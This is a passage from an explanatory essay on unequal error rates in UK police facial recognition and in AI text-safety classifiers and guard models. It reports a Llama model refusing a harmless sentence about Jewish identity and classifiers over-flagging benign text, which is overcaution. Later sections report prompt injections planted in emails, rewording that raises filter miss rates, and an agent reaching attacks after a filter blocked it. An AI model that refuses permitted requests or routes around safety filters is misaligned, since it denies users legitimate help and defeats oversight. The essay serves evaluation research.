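The hundredfold ratio between Black and white women drew the most attention, but it is the least certain figure in the results. The FPIR for white volunteers is 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04%. A standard error as large as the rate is expected if all the group's false positives came from one person, and a rate this low suggests that only one search produced a false positive. One more false positive for a white woman would have roughly halved the ratio. The gap itself is much better established, because the rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points and is very unlikely to be near 0.1%.

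That standard error also suggests that the system repeatedly matched some of the 60 Black women to strangers and never did so for others. If these women supplied an average number of photographs each, they account for about 590 searches. Independent errors across that many searches would give a standard error of about 1.2 points, less than half the actual figure.

### Who ends up on the list

The direct harm from a false match falls on someone in the database, whom police may now treat as a possible suspect, rather than on the unknown person in the picture. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so the effect on each group depends on both the algorithm and whose pictures police run through the system.

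To estimate the combined effect, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, the top-ranked false candidates were distributed as follows:

| Group | Share of searches | Share of top-ranked false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
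| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the mix of pictures can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. That is true of the totals, since white men make up 4% of false candidates with an even mix of pictures and 29% with this one. But Black women still appear among the false candidates about nine times as often as their share of searches would predict, and white men less than half as often.

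These shares come from a test database with equal numbers of each group, and the PND almost certainly isn't balanced that way. If the PND followed the same arrest figures, it would contain about six times as many images of Black women as the test database and 84 times as many of white women. More images mean more chances of a false match, so at a given threshold both groups' rates would probably be higher in use than in the test. White women's rate would probably rise more, so the real ratio is probably well below 100.

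### Why police reversed a stricter threshold

Police chiefs knew of the problem more than a year before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to trace what happened. In September 2024 the chiefs learned that the laboratory had found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the differences. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

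The documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Wilding and Boffey don't report how many of the lost leads were correct, so we can't tell from their account whether that description is right. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed about 7% of the correct matches and all the false ones. If real cases followed that pattern, most of the lost leads would have been false. But the volunteers' photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred CCTV still can get a low score even when compared with the right person's photograph, so a stricter threshold might discard far more correct matches in real investigations.

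Scottish figures suggest that useful matches are rare. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, an independent watchdog, reported that 3,813 PND searches in 2023–24 produced 57 positive matches or leads (1.5%). If forces elsewhere had similar results, the 14% of searches that still returned a face could have included every useful match, but nobody can tell from these totals whether they did.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the two reporters which threshold was in use after the reversal, but it was probably 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds a person who is in the database in "over 99%" of searches. In the laboratory's results, the true positive rate was 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. The Home Office says the same results show that the algorithm is more likely to produce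 false matches for some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances".

Forces don't seem to have returned to the stricter setting since. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that police inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The source is weak, but its total is consistent with the Home Office's figure of 25,000 searches a month, and 74% is far above the 14% found at the stricter setting.

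The data protection regulator was also not kept informed. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### The live system in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses a live system that compares passers-by with a watchlist, and an earlier test of it was more reassuring. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested its algorithm, NEC's NeoFace, and found no statistically significant difference between groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above, but did find differences below 0.6. The force's earlier trials used a threshold of 0.55, so the reassuring result doesn't apply to them.

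A threshold of 0.6 on NEC's scale isn't necessarily less strict than 0.8 on Cognitec's, because each algorithm calculates its scores differently. A police force that changes supplier therefore needs a new test before choosing a threshold.

The live system's alerts at a threshold of 0.6 have mostly been correct. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, 2,067 of the system's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5% in actual use. But ten false alerts are too few to show whether some groups face a higher risk of a false alert than others, and we can't tell from alerts how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed.

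When errors are rare, a finding of "no significant difference" may mean that the groups fare equally, or only that the test produced too few errors to tell. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's software had a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, yet the laboratory considered the differences at that setting too small to count as significant.

### Do human reviewers catch the false matches?

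Officials defend the lower threshold by saying that the software never makes the decision. A trained operator and an investigating officer both look at each match, which the Home Office says reduces the risk of investigating the wrong person. The argument has some force, because a wrongly matched person suffers very little harm if the operator rejects the match in a few seconds. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained.

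The laboratory's test can't support this defence, because it didn't cover human review. Review might also leave the bias in place. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of false matches, whatever the group. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of searches that end in a false match would fall from 9.9% to about 0.5% for Black women, and from 0.1% to 0.005% for white women. Both rates would be much lower, but the ratio between them would be the same. Review would narrow that ratio only if reviewers rejected a larger share of the false matches for Black women than of those for white women.

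Reviewers also have a hard time spotting wrong candidates. The software picks the most similar faces out of millions, so even the wrong ones tend to look like the person in the picture. The investigating officer's check is hardly independent of the operator's, since the officer sees a face that the operator has already confirmed.

In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported on how forces use these searches. The Home Office had requested the inspection when it published the test results. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the main findings. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Others did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a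 possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which makes the results less reliable.

The inspectors found the worst errors in only a few cases, so these findings don't show that review usually fails. But the official defence depends on everyone following the procedure, and some officers didn't know what it was. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is also weak evidence, because police can question an innocent person without arresting them. Poor records would hide other mistakes. CaraComp says the inspectors found that forces did not always log their searches, and the ICO asked for clearer record keeping after its own audits in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*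 reports that those audits found better compliance for live face recognition than for retrospective searches.

At this volume, even careful reviewers could make many mistakes. If 74% of 291,341 searches returned a face, reviewers had about 216,000 lists to check in a year. If half of those lists contained only wrong people, and reviewers accepted someone from one in every 100 of those, investigators would receive more than 1,000 false leads a year. Police could measure the actual rate for each group by giving reviewers lists known to contain only wrong people and counting how often they accept a face.

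### The replacement algorithm and the new law

The Home Office's other remedy is a new algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national face-matching service. The ministry planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. In November the inspectorate reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that forces were using Cognitec's software when it inspected them.

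The National Physical Laboratory also tested Idemia's algorithm. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says that this algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm had "no statistically significant bias", without mentioning the settings. The settings matter because Cognitec's algorithm also had some at which its false positives showed no significant differences, and forces rejected a stricter setting because it gave them too few leads. The new algorithm will be an improvement if it still finds most people at a threshold where false matches are rare for every group. The summary gives neither the threshold nor the error rates, and refers readers to the laboratory's full report for them.

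According to the summary, police can also change the new service's settings nationally as a matter of operational policy. They could lower the threshold again if forces complained about too few leads, and the favourable test result would no longer apply.

New legislation may bring more outside scrutiny of such decisions. On November 4, 2026, the government announced safeguards for police face recognition and an independent watchdog to oversee it (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). A week later, the inspectorate warned that there was still "no comprehensive statutory framework" for the technology, which made it harder for forces to know what safeguards the public needed.

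## Do text safety classifiers hide similar differences?

Text classifiers also make different errors for different groups, but the worst-affected group and the kind of error vary by classifier. Evaluators can divide text by its language, topic and type of harm, by the people it mentions, and by the writer's dialect or first language. The writer often isn't one of the people mentioned, so a filter that reacts to the word "Muslim" affects journalists and historians as well as Muslims who describe their own lives.

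### Words that name a group

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, studied this problem early. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), they trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled as toxic or not. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

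The cause was in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 10% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, then more than half of those containing the word were toxic. A classifier that treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity would then be right more often than not on those comments.

Dixon and colleagues measured the effect by putting about 50 identity terms into sentence templates, half of them toxic and half harmless, to make 77,000 test sentences. They then added to the training data 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the worst-affected words. This reduced the total variation in false positive rates between terms by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages didn't reduce it. The AUROC on ordinary comments was 0.960 without the balancing passages and 0.959 with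 them, so anyone watching only that figure would have missed both the bias and the improvement.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, showed how a classifier can rank comments about a group well and still treat them badly. They calculated AUROC separately for different pairs of sentences, using two versions of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier:

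| Sentences compared | "gay", early version | "gay", later version | "homosexual", early version | "homosexual", later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic and harmless, both with the word | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Toxic without the word, harmless with it | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Toxic with the word, harmless without it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Among sentences containing "homosexual", the early version almost always scored toxic ones higher than harmless ones. But harmless sentences with the word scored higher than toxic sentences without it 57% of the time. The word raised all the scores, as in the earlier two-group example, so a threshold that suited other sentences produced many false positives among sentences with the word.

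The later version did less well on real comments than on templates. Borkan and colleagues tested it on 1.8 million comments from online forums, 450,000 of which had labels for the identities they mentioned. The bias fell in short comments, which the repair had targeted, but changed much less across comments of all lengths. It did not improve in short comments mentioning Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless training examples.

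Commercial services still had the problem years later. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them in 2024, so current versions may behave differently. On ToxiGen, a collection of partly machine-written statements about minority groups, Google's moderation service was 62.7% accurate and Perspective 61.6%. Google's service wrongly flagged 39.1% of the harmless statements and missed 35.5% of the hateful ones. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. A website that chose between them by accuracy would not have known that Google's service was likely to flag many more of its users' harmless posts, while Perspective was likely to expose them to many more hateful ones.

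Google's errors were also uneven. Of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, the service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

OpenAI's service varied much less across groups than Google's. Hartmann and colleagues used a version of AUROC calculated on texts about one group mixed with a sample of all texts. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's results ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 across eight groups, while Google's ranged from 0.41 to 0.76. Large differences between groups on this measure are therefore avoidable.

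Chatbots can make the same mistake without a separate classifier. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3-8B that refused to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity."

### Dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a case where the group with higher accuracy also had far more false positives. They trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that annotators had labelled offensive, hateful or neither, and used another model to infer each tweet's dialect from its words.

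| Dialect | Accuracy | Tweets wrongly classified as offensive, as a share of those not labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| All tweets | 91.4% | 17.9% |

The classifier's errors of all kinds made up only 5.7% of the African American English tweets, even though it got 46.3% of those not labelled offensive wrong. Both figures are possible because few of the tweets lacked the offensive label, at most 12.3% (5.7 divided by 46.3). A rule that called every tweet in this dialect offensive would have been right at least 87% of the time. The tweets weren't typical, because the researchers who collected them had started from a list of hate-speech terms.

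Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the classifier on more ordinary tweets. It was about twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Among tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, it was 1.5 times as likely to flag those by African American authors. These tweets had no labels, so the differences in flagging show differences in errors only if the groups post offensive tweets equally often.

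Others soon found the same pattern. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found racial bias in all of them. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that Toxic-BERT, an open toxicity classifier, gives higher scores to African American English and has a higher false positive rate for it at every threshold except the extremes. Adjusting a single threshold for everyone could therefore reduce the gap but not close it.

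More recent results show that this pattern doesn't extend to every dialect or every classifier. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model translate 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests for images into five English dialects. They ran the results through several filters, including the open classifier NSFW-T at a threshold of 0.5 and OpenAI's moderation service:

| Dialect | Harmless requests flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful requests caught by NSFW-T | Harmful requests caught by OpenAI |
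|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

For African American English, NSFW-T's false positive rate and true positive rate both rose by about 17 percentage points, as they would if all the scores had shifted upward. For Chicano English, the false positive rate rose by 28 points and the true positive rate by less than five, so the filter also became worse at separating harmful from harmless requests. Indian English made almost no difference, and Jamaican English had fewer false positives than Standard American English.

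OpenAI's service flagged at most about 0.25% of harmless requests in any dialect, so its false positive rate could barely differ between dialects. It missed slightly more harmful requests in some dialects than in others.

Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain NSFW-T's results. Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard requests until the errors shifted a language model's numerical representation of each text as much as translation had. These errors changed the false positive rate by less than half a percentage point.

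Adding a small amount of dialect data to training may fix the problem. When Kim and colleagues trained a similar classifier only on Standard American English, it averaged 95% accuracy but scored only 68% on its worst combination of dialect and type of request. When dialect examples made up 1% of the training data, the worst result rose above 99%. But such high scores suggest that the test was easy. The harmless requests came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a safety benchmark, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize the source. No native speakers checked the dialect translations, so the size of the effect in real dialect writing is uncertain.

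### Writers working in a second language

AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text, can be much less accurate for some groups of writers than for others. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) describes a test of seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays but classified an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated.

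All seven detectors were wrong about the same 18 TOEFL essays. Those essays had unusually low perplexity, meaning a language model could easily predict their wording. Someone with a limited English vocabulary may write more predictable sentences, and the detectors seem to have treated predictability as a sign of AI. But the two sets of essays also differed in their tasks and probably in their writers' ages, so first language may not explain the whole gap.

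A later study of letters to a dermatology journal found that detectors made fewer errors on unedited writing but many on writing edited with ChatGPT. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human, according to Du and Koga's *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (2025). *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) reports that detectors marked 75% to 85% of the letters as AI-generated after ChatGPT had edited them for readability, regardless of the writers' language background.

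Published letters are more polished than exam essays, so the study doesn't refute the earlier result. It also used authors' countries as a proxy for their first language, and Du and Koga point out that many researchers in the United States grew up speaking a language other than English. But the study suggests another way non-native writers could face more false accusations, if they use AI editing more often than native speakers do.

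### Languages

Most safety classifiers learn mainly from English examples, and in other languages they usually err by missing harmful content. *SEALGuard* (2025), which introduces a competing product, reports that OpenAI's moderation service caught 59.7% of unsafe prompts in English but 29.4% of those in nine Southeast Asian languages.

A classifier can have high accuracy and still miss many harmful prompts. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 was 81% accurate on PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test set, but caught only 58% of the harmful prompts. These figures and the model's 96% precision imply that about 57% of the test prompts were safe and that it wrongly flagged only about 2% of those. Its many correct answers on safe prompts kept its accuracy high.

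Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both kinds of error in 11 languages. Their test used hateful statements without slurs or swear words, and harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult in order to condemn it. Native speakers had written or checked the statements. These are some of the results for two guard models, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard:

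| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard | Hateful missed, Qwen3Guard | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hateful missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Across 11 languages, the share of harmless statements each model flagged varied no more than it would by chance, but the share of hateful statements each model missed varied far more. Hindi had the lowest false positive rate of any language with both models, so a report that gave only false positive rates would have made Hindi speakers look the best served.

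A separate threshold for Hindi would barely help. Both models had an AUROC of 0.54 on the Hindi statements, hardly better than guessing, whereas individual native speakers averaged 92% accuracy across the two classes. To catch more hate, an operator would have to flag nearly as many additional harmless statements.

Larger models helped some languages much more than others. The average AUROC for nine languages rose from 0.65 with Qwen3Guard's smallest version to 0.81 with the 8-billion-parameter version. The Arabic score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and the Hindi score stayed at 0.54. An operator who saw only the average would not know that the larger model was no better in Hindi.

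The authors work for or advise a company that sells moderation software. They also tested the guard models on hate speech, although developers built these models to judge requests to chatbots. The comparison between languages is therefore more informative than the error rates.

### Types of harm

A classifier's miss rate can also depend on how openly a text expresses harm. In tests by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed 21% of toxic comments in a collection of mostly explicit abuse, 55% in a collection of social stereotypes, and 75% in ToxiGen, where the hate is usually implicit. Its accuracy on the three collections was 88%, 60% and 62%, respectively. A company that tested only on explicit abuse would expect to miss about one hateful message in five, but might miss three in four if its users mostly expressed hate implicitly.

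Published error rates by harm category are often based on very few cases. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of tests unrelated to the PolyGuard model, includes harmless legal requests in six risk categories. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged between 40% and 100% of them, depending on the category. On another set of legal requests, the guard model WildGuard wrongly flagged 3.6% on average, with rates ranging from 0 to 20%. Many of its rates are fractions such as 1 in 10 or 2 in 15, so one or two prompts could account for much of the variation.

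Dividing a test by language as well as harm category leaves even fewer prompts in each group. According to *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), the MultiJail benchmark has 3,150 prompts in 10 languages and 18 harm categories. That is an average of 17.5 prompts per group, and in a group of that size a single miss changes the miss rate by almost six percentage points.

A very low false positive rate in a category may also just mean that the classifier rarely flags anything. In the first *Poly-Guard* test, several models flagged no harmless requests, while Llama Guard 2 flagged every one. Without the matching true positive rates, readers can't tell which of the models with no false positives were good at catching harmful requests.

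### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A hard benign case is a harmless text that shares words or a subject with harmful ones. XSTest, a well-known set of such prompts for language models, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Much like lookalike strangers in face tests, these cases show whether a classifier can make the distinctions that matter. Recipes and holiday plans are a weaker test because they are easy to tell apart from bomb instructions.

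A test with only easy prompts understates the false positive rate. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of easy harmless prompts and 26% of hard ones (the latter is about Qwen3Guard's rate for English in the table above). If 1% of harmless traffic is hard, the overall false positive rate is 0.36%, more than three times the rate on the easy test, and hard prompts account for nearly three quarters of the false flags. The filter would repeatedly flag the people who send hard prompts, such as security researchers or members of a group that attracts abuse.

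Accuracy also varies among hard cases. Sabadin and colleagues note that in an earlier test, four hate-speech classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves. Harmless swearing is common enough for classifiers to learn from, while reclaimed slurs are rarer and used mostly within particular communities. The smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged about 65% of replies condemning hate speech and 52% of reclaimed slurs. An average over all hard cases would therefore depend on how many of each kind the test included.

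As with Shire and Kim's difficult prompts, error rates on hard cases help compare classifiers and predict who will face false alarms. To estimate an overall error rate, an operator also needs to know how common the hard cases are.

Test writers can also misjudge which queries a classifier will get wrong. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote simple queries in 13 language settings and harder ones phrased as professional or bureaucratic enquiries. The harder safe queries mentioned forbidden subjects for legitimate reasons, which should have caused more false positives, but PolyGuard's false positive rate fell from 22% to 2%. Its true positive rate also fell, from 67% to 21%, so the formal style probably lowered its scores for safe and unsafe queries alike. Anyone who tested only the safe queries would have concluded that PolyGuard performed well on the harder ones.

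### Who decides what counts as an error?

Text classifiers can make unequal errors for one of the same reasons face recognition systems do. When a dialect or an identity word raises all of a group's scores, a single threshold gives that group more false positives and fewer misses, as it did for Black women in the mugshot tests. These errors are harder to measure in text. Whether two photographs show the same person is a factual question that evaluators can usually check against official records. They have no such record of whether a joke is offensive, so they rely on annotators, who may share the classifier's bias.

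Biased labels can hide false positives. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmless messages in one dialect, but annotators wrongly label 200 of them offensive. A classifier trained on similar labels flags those 200 and 40 others. Evaluators would record the 200 flags as correct and count only 40 false positives among the 800 messages labeled harmless, a rate of 5%. The real false positive rate is 24%, because all 240 flagged messages were harmless.

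Sap and colleagues showed that annotators' judgments depend on what they know about the writer. They asked annotators whether tweets could seem offensive to anyone, and scored the answers from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes". The average for tweets in African American English was 0.55 when annotators saw only the text, and 0.44 when they also learned the tweet's likely dialect. Three quarters of the annotators were white, so a different group might have given different answers. The 46.3% false positive rate in the same study relies on labels from annotators who weren't told the likely dialect, so the true rate could be higher.

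Replacing human annotators with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 18 of 19 models rated texts in African American English as more toxic than equivalent texts in Standard American English. The average difference was small, at 0.09 points, compared with 0.77 points for how professional the texts sounded, but it could still matter for texts near the boundary between harmless and toxic.

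Annotators sometimes disagree because the case really is disputed. In the French part of the test that Sabadin and colleagues used, native speakers judged 55% of the supposedly harmless statements to be hateful. A classifier that agreed with them would have a false positive rate of 55% by the test's official labels.

Evaluators and developers may also define harm differently. Zhao and colleagues took their rules from 17 laws and policy documents on AI, while most guard models use their developers' own lists of harms. On the harder queries, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 4% of violations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 72%. But Zhao and colleagues had given gpt-oss-safeguard, and not Qwen3Guard, the relevant rule with each query, so the gap may reflect that extra information as well as a difference in ability.

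## How do error rates change after deployment?

A developer measures a classifier's error rates on a fixed set of cases, but live traffic keeps changing. Even if nobody moves the threshold, the false positive rate changes when different harmless cases arrive, when the same cases get different scores, or when the company revises its definition of harmless. The true positive rate changes for the same reasons when they affect harmful cases. A change in the prevalence of harmful cases alone affects precision but neither rate.

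The inputs to a classifier may change after deployment because people find new uses for the product or learn to get around its filter. A probe's scores also change when the company updates the language model whose activations the probe uses.

### New kinds of input

Meta built Llama Guard 3 to recognize harmful content in conversations, but Ray used it to check what AI agents were about to do. On a curated set of 60 actions, the 8-billion-parameter version flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted actions. On AgentDojo, it flagged 54% of 35 injected instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of 97 legitimate tasks. The miss rate rose from 15% to 46% while the false positive rate barely changed, so a company that relied on complaints about blocked tasks would not have noticed the increase in misses.

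Ray's explanation is that a list of harmful content covers only part of what an agent must not do. An instruction to pay a bill contains nothing offensive, but it is an attack if a stranger planted it in an email. The AgentDojo test gave Llama Guard the text of each instruction but not its source, which may explain some of the misses.

Labeling where an instruction came from helps only if the model uses that information. Ray tested other models on 123 pairs of cases that differed only in whether an instruction came from the user or from untrusted text. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the untrusted version as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the other 108.

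*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) found a similar pattern with three other guard models on 13 public datasets, which cover harmful requests, prompt injections and attempts to extract information. Average accuracy ranged from 58% to 69%. The models wrongly flagged only 6% to 10% of harmless inputs on average, but missed 46% to 59% of harmful ones. Similarly, age checks let more minors through when the photographs were poorer.

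### Users who adapt to the filter

Someone whose message is blocked can reword it and try again. Only the harmful messages change, so misses rise while the false positive rate stays the same. Ray tested one fixed change of wording on all 35 AgentDojo violations, using 11 general-purpose language models to score them. At a threshold of 0.5, eight of the models missed significantly more violations after the change, with miss rates rising by 20 to 60 percentage points. The experiment didn't measure how often real users reword blocked messages, or how often they would succeed against a filter whose scores they can't see.

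Rewording also weakens any guarantee that an operator calculates from ordinary violations. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that at most 5% of an agent's runs end in a violation, and each run has ten steps. If rewording can raise the miss rate by up to two percentage points at each step, the limit under Ray's formula rises from 5% to 25% (5 + 10 × 2).

AI agents also react to a filter, even when nobody is trying to evade it. Ray ran an agent on 389 simulated tasks, with and without a filter that checked each action. A lenient filter stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only when the filter was on. Ray attributes these to the agent trying something else after the filter blocked its first choice, although random variation between runs may explain some of them. A stricter filter stopped 34 attacks and let only five new ones succeed, but it blocked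 most of the agent's actions. Error rates measured on actions recorded without a filter would not have revealed the new attacks, because the agent took the actions that led to them only in response to the filter.

### A changed policy

A company can change a filter's error rates just by changing its own rules. Suppose a filter catches 90 of 100 harmful messages. The company then bans another type of message, and the filter flags 10 of the 100 messages of that type. The true positive rate falls from 90% to 50%, although every message has the same score as before.

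Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested classifiers on a rule that some of them had not been trained on. Under this rule, a chatbot reply that agrees to help with a harmful request is a violation, even if it contains nothing harmful. On one of two datasets, the detection rates of Llama Guard 3 and Beaver were about 12 percentage points lower for this rule than for the rules they were trained on. WildGuard, which was trained on the rule, caught 91% of its violations.

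Sandoval and Topcu adapted the classifiers without retraining them by adding two small probes that read each classifier's activations. One estimates whether a "safe" verdict is wrong under the new policy, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The system reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right. The researchers trained the probes on examples that a language model had labelled according to the policy.

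This raised agreement with the policy for all three classifiers on both datasets. Beaver's agreement rose the most, from 78.7% to 92.0%, and the probes caught 81% of the unsafe exchanges that Beaver had passed. But the share of safe exchanges wrongly flagged rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. If only one exchange in 1,000 were unsafe and these rates stayed the same, using the probes would lower agreement from about 98% to about 91%. An operator with such traffic would need to reverse "safe" verdicts much less readily.

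### An updated model under an old probe

A probe's threshold can become wrong as soon as a company replaces the language model, even if what users write and what the company forbids stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what happens when a company keeps the old probe and threshold after such a replacement.

The researchers trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold so that at most 1% of a separate set of benign prompts scored at or above it. They then ran the test prompts through each updated model and applied the old probe and threshold to its activations. The study covers 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for 18 tests in total. Each result is an average over five versions of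 the probe and 1,000 ways of dividing the benign prompts between setting the threshold and testing it.

| Update | FPR after, as a multiple of FPR before | TPR before | TPR after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, chat models | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
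| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, chat models | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat models | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The largest rise in FPR was from 1.01% to 15.12%, for the first update in the table. The multiple of 17.4 averages the ratios from the individual divisions, so it differs from 15.12 / 1.01. On a million benign prompts, false alarms would increase from about 10,000 to about 151,000. Across all 18 tests, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and a published check for outdated probes that relies on AUROC gave no warning in any of the 18 tests.

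The true positive rate rose in all ten tests where the false positive rate doubled. A company that checked only harmful prompts after the first Mistral update would have seen its detection rate double and might have concluded that the probe had improved. After the other Mistral update, its users would have seen fewer false alarms, but the probe would have missed almost two thirds of harmful prompts.

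Most of the increases in the false positive rate (FPR) came from replacing a base model, which only continues text, with another kind of model, usually a chat model. A company that runs a chatbot is more likely to replace one chat model with another. Of the eight updates from one chat model to another, one doubled the FPR, one cut it by about 95%, and six changed it by less than a factor of two. The tests on base models also used a different input format, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

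Whether an update raises or lowers the error rate can depend on how the probe works. The Llama update doubled the FPR of the probes in the table, which average the activations over the user's message. When Shire and Kim used probes that read only the last position in the prompt, the same update more than halved the FPR. A company therefore can't rely on somebody else's results to tell how an update will affect its own probe.

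False positive rates can rise most on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. After the first update, a probe on one of Mistral's middle layers flagged 48.0% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, up from 5.3%. Training a model to be safer can also raise a probe's false positive rate more than ordinary training does. After 25 training steps on safety data, the rate reached 21 times its target at the worst-affected layer, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of general instruction training. This comparison is based on one model and one training run of each kind.

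### Why a small shift multiplies false alarms

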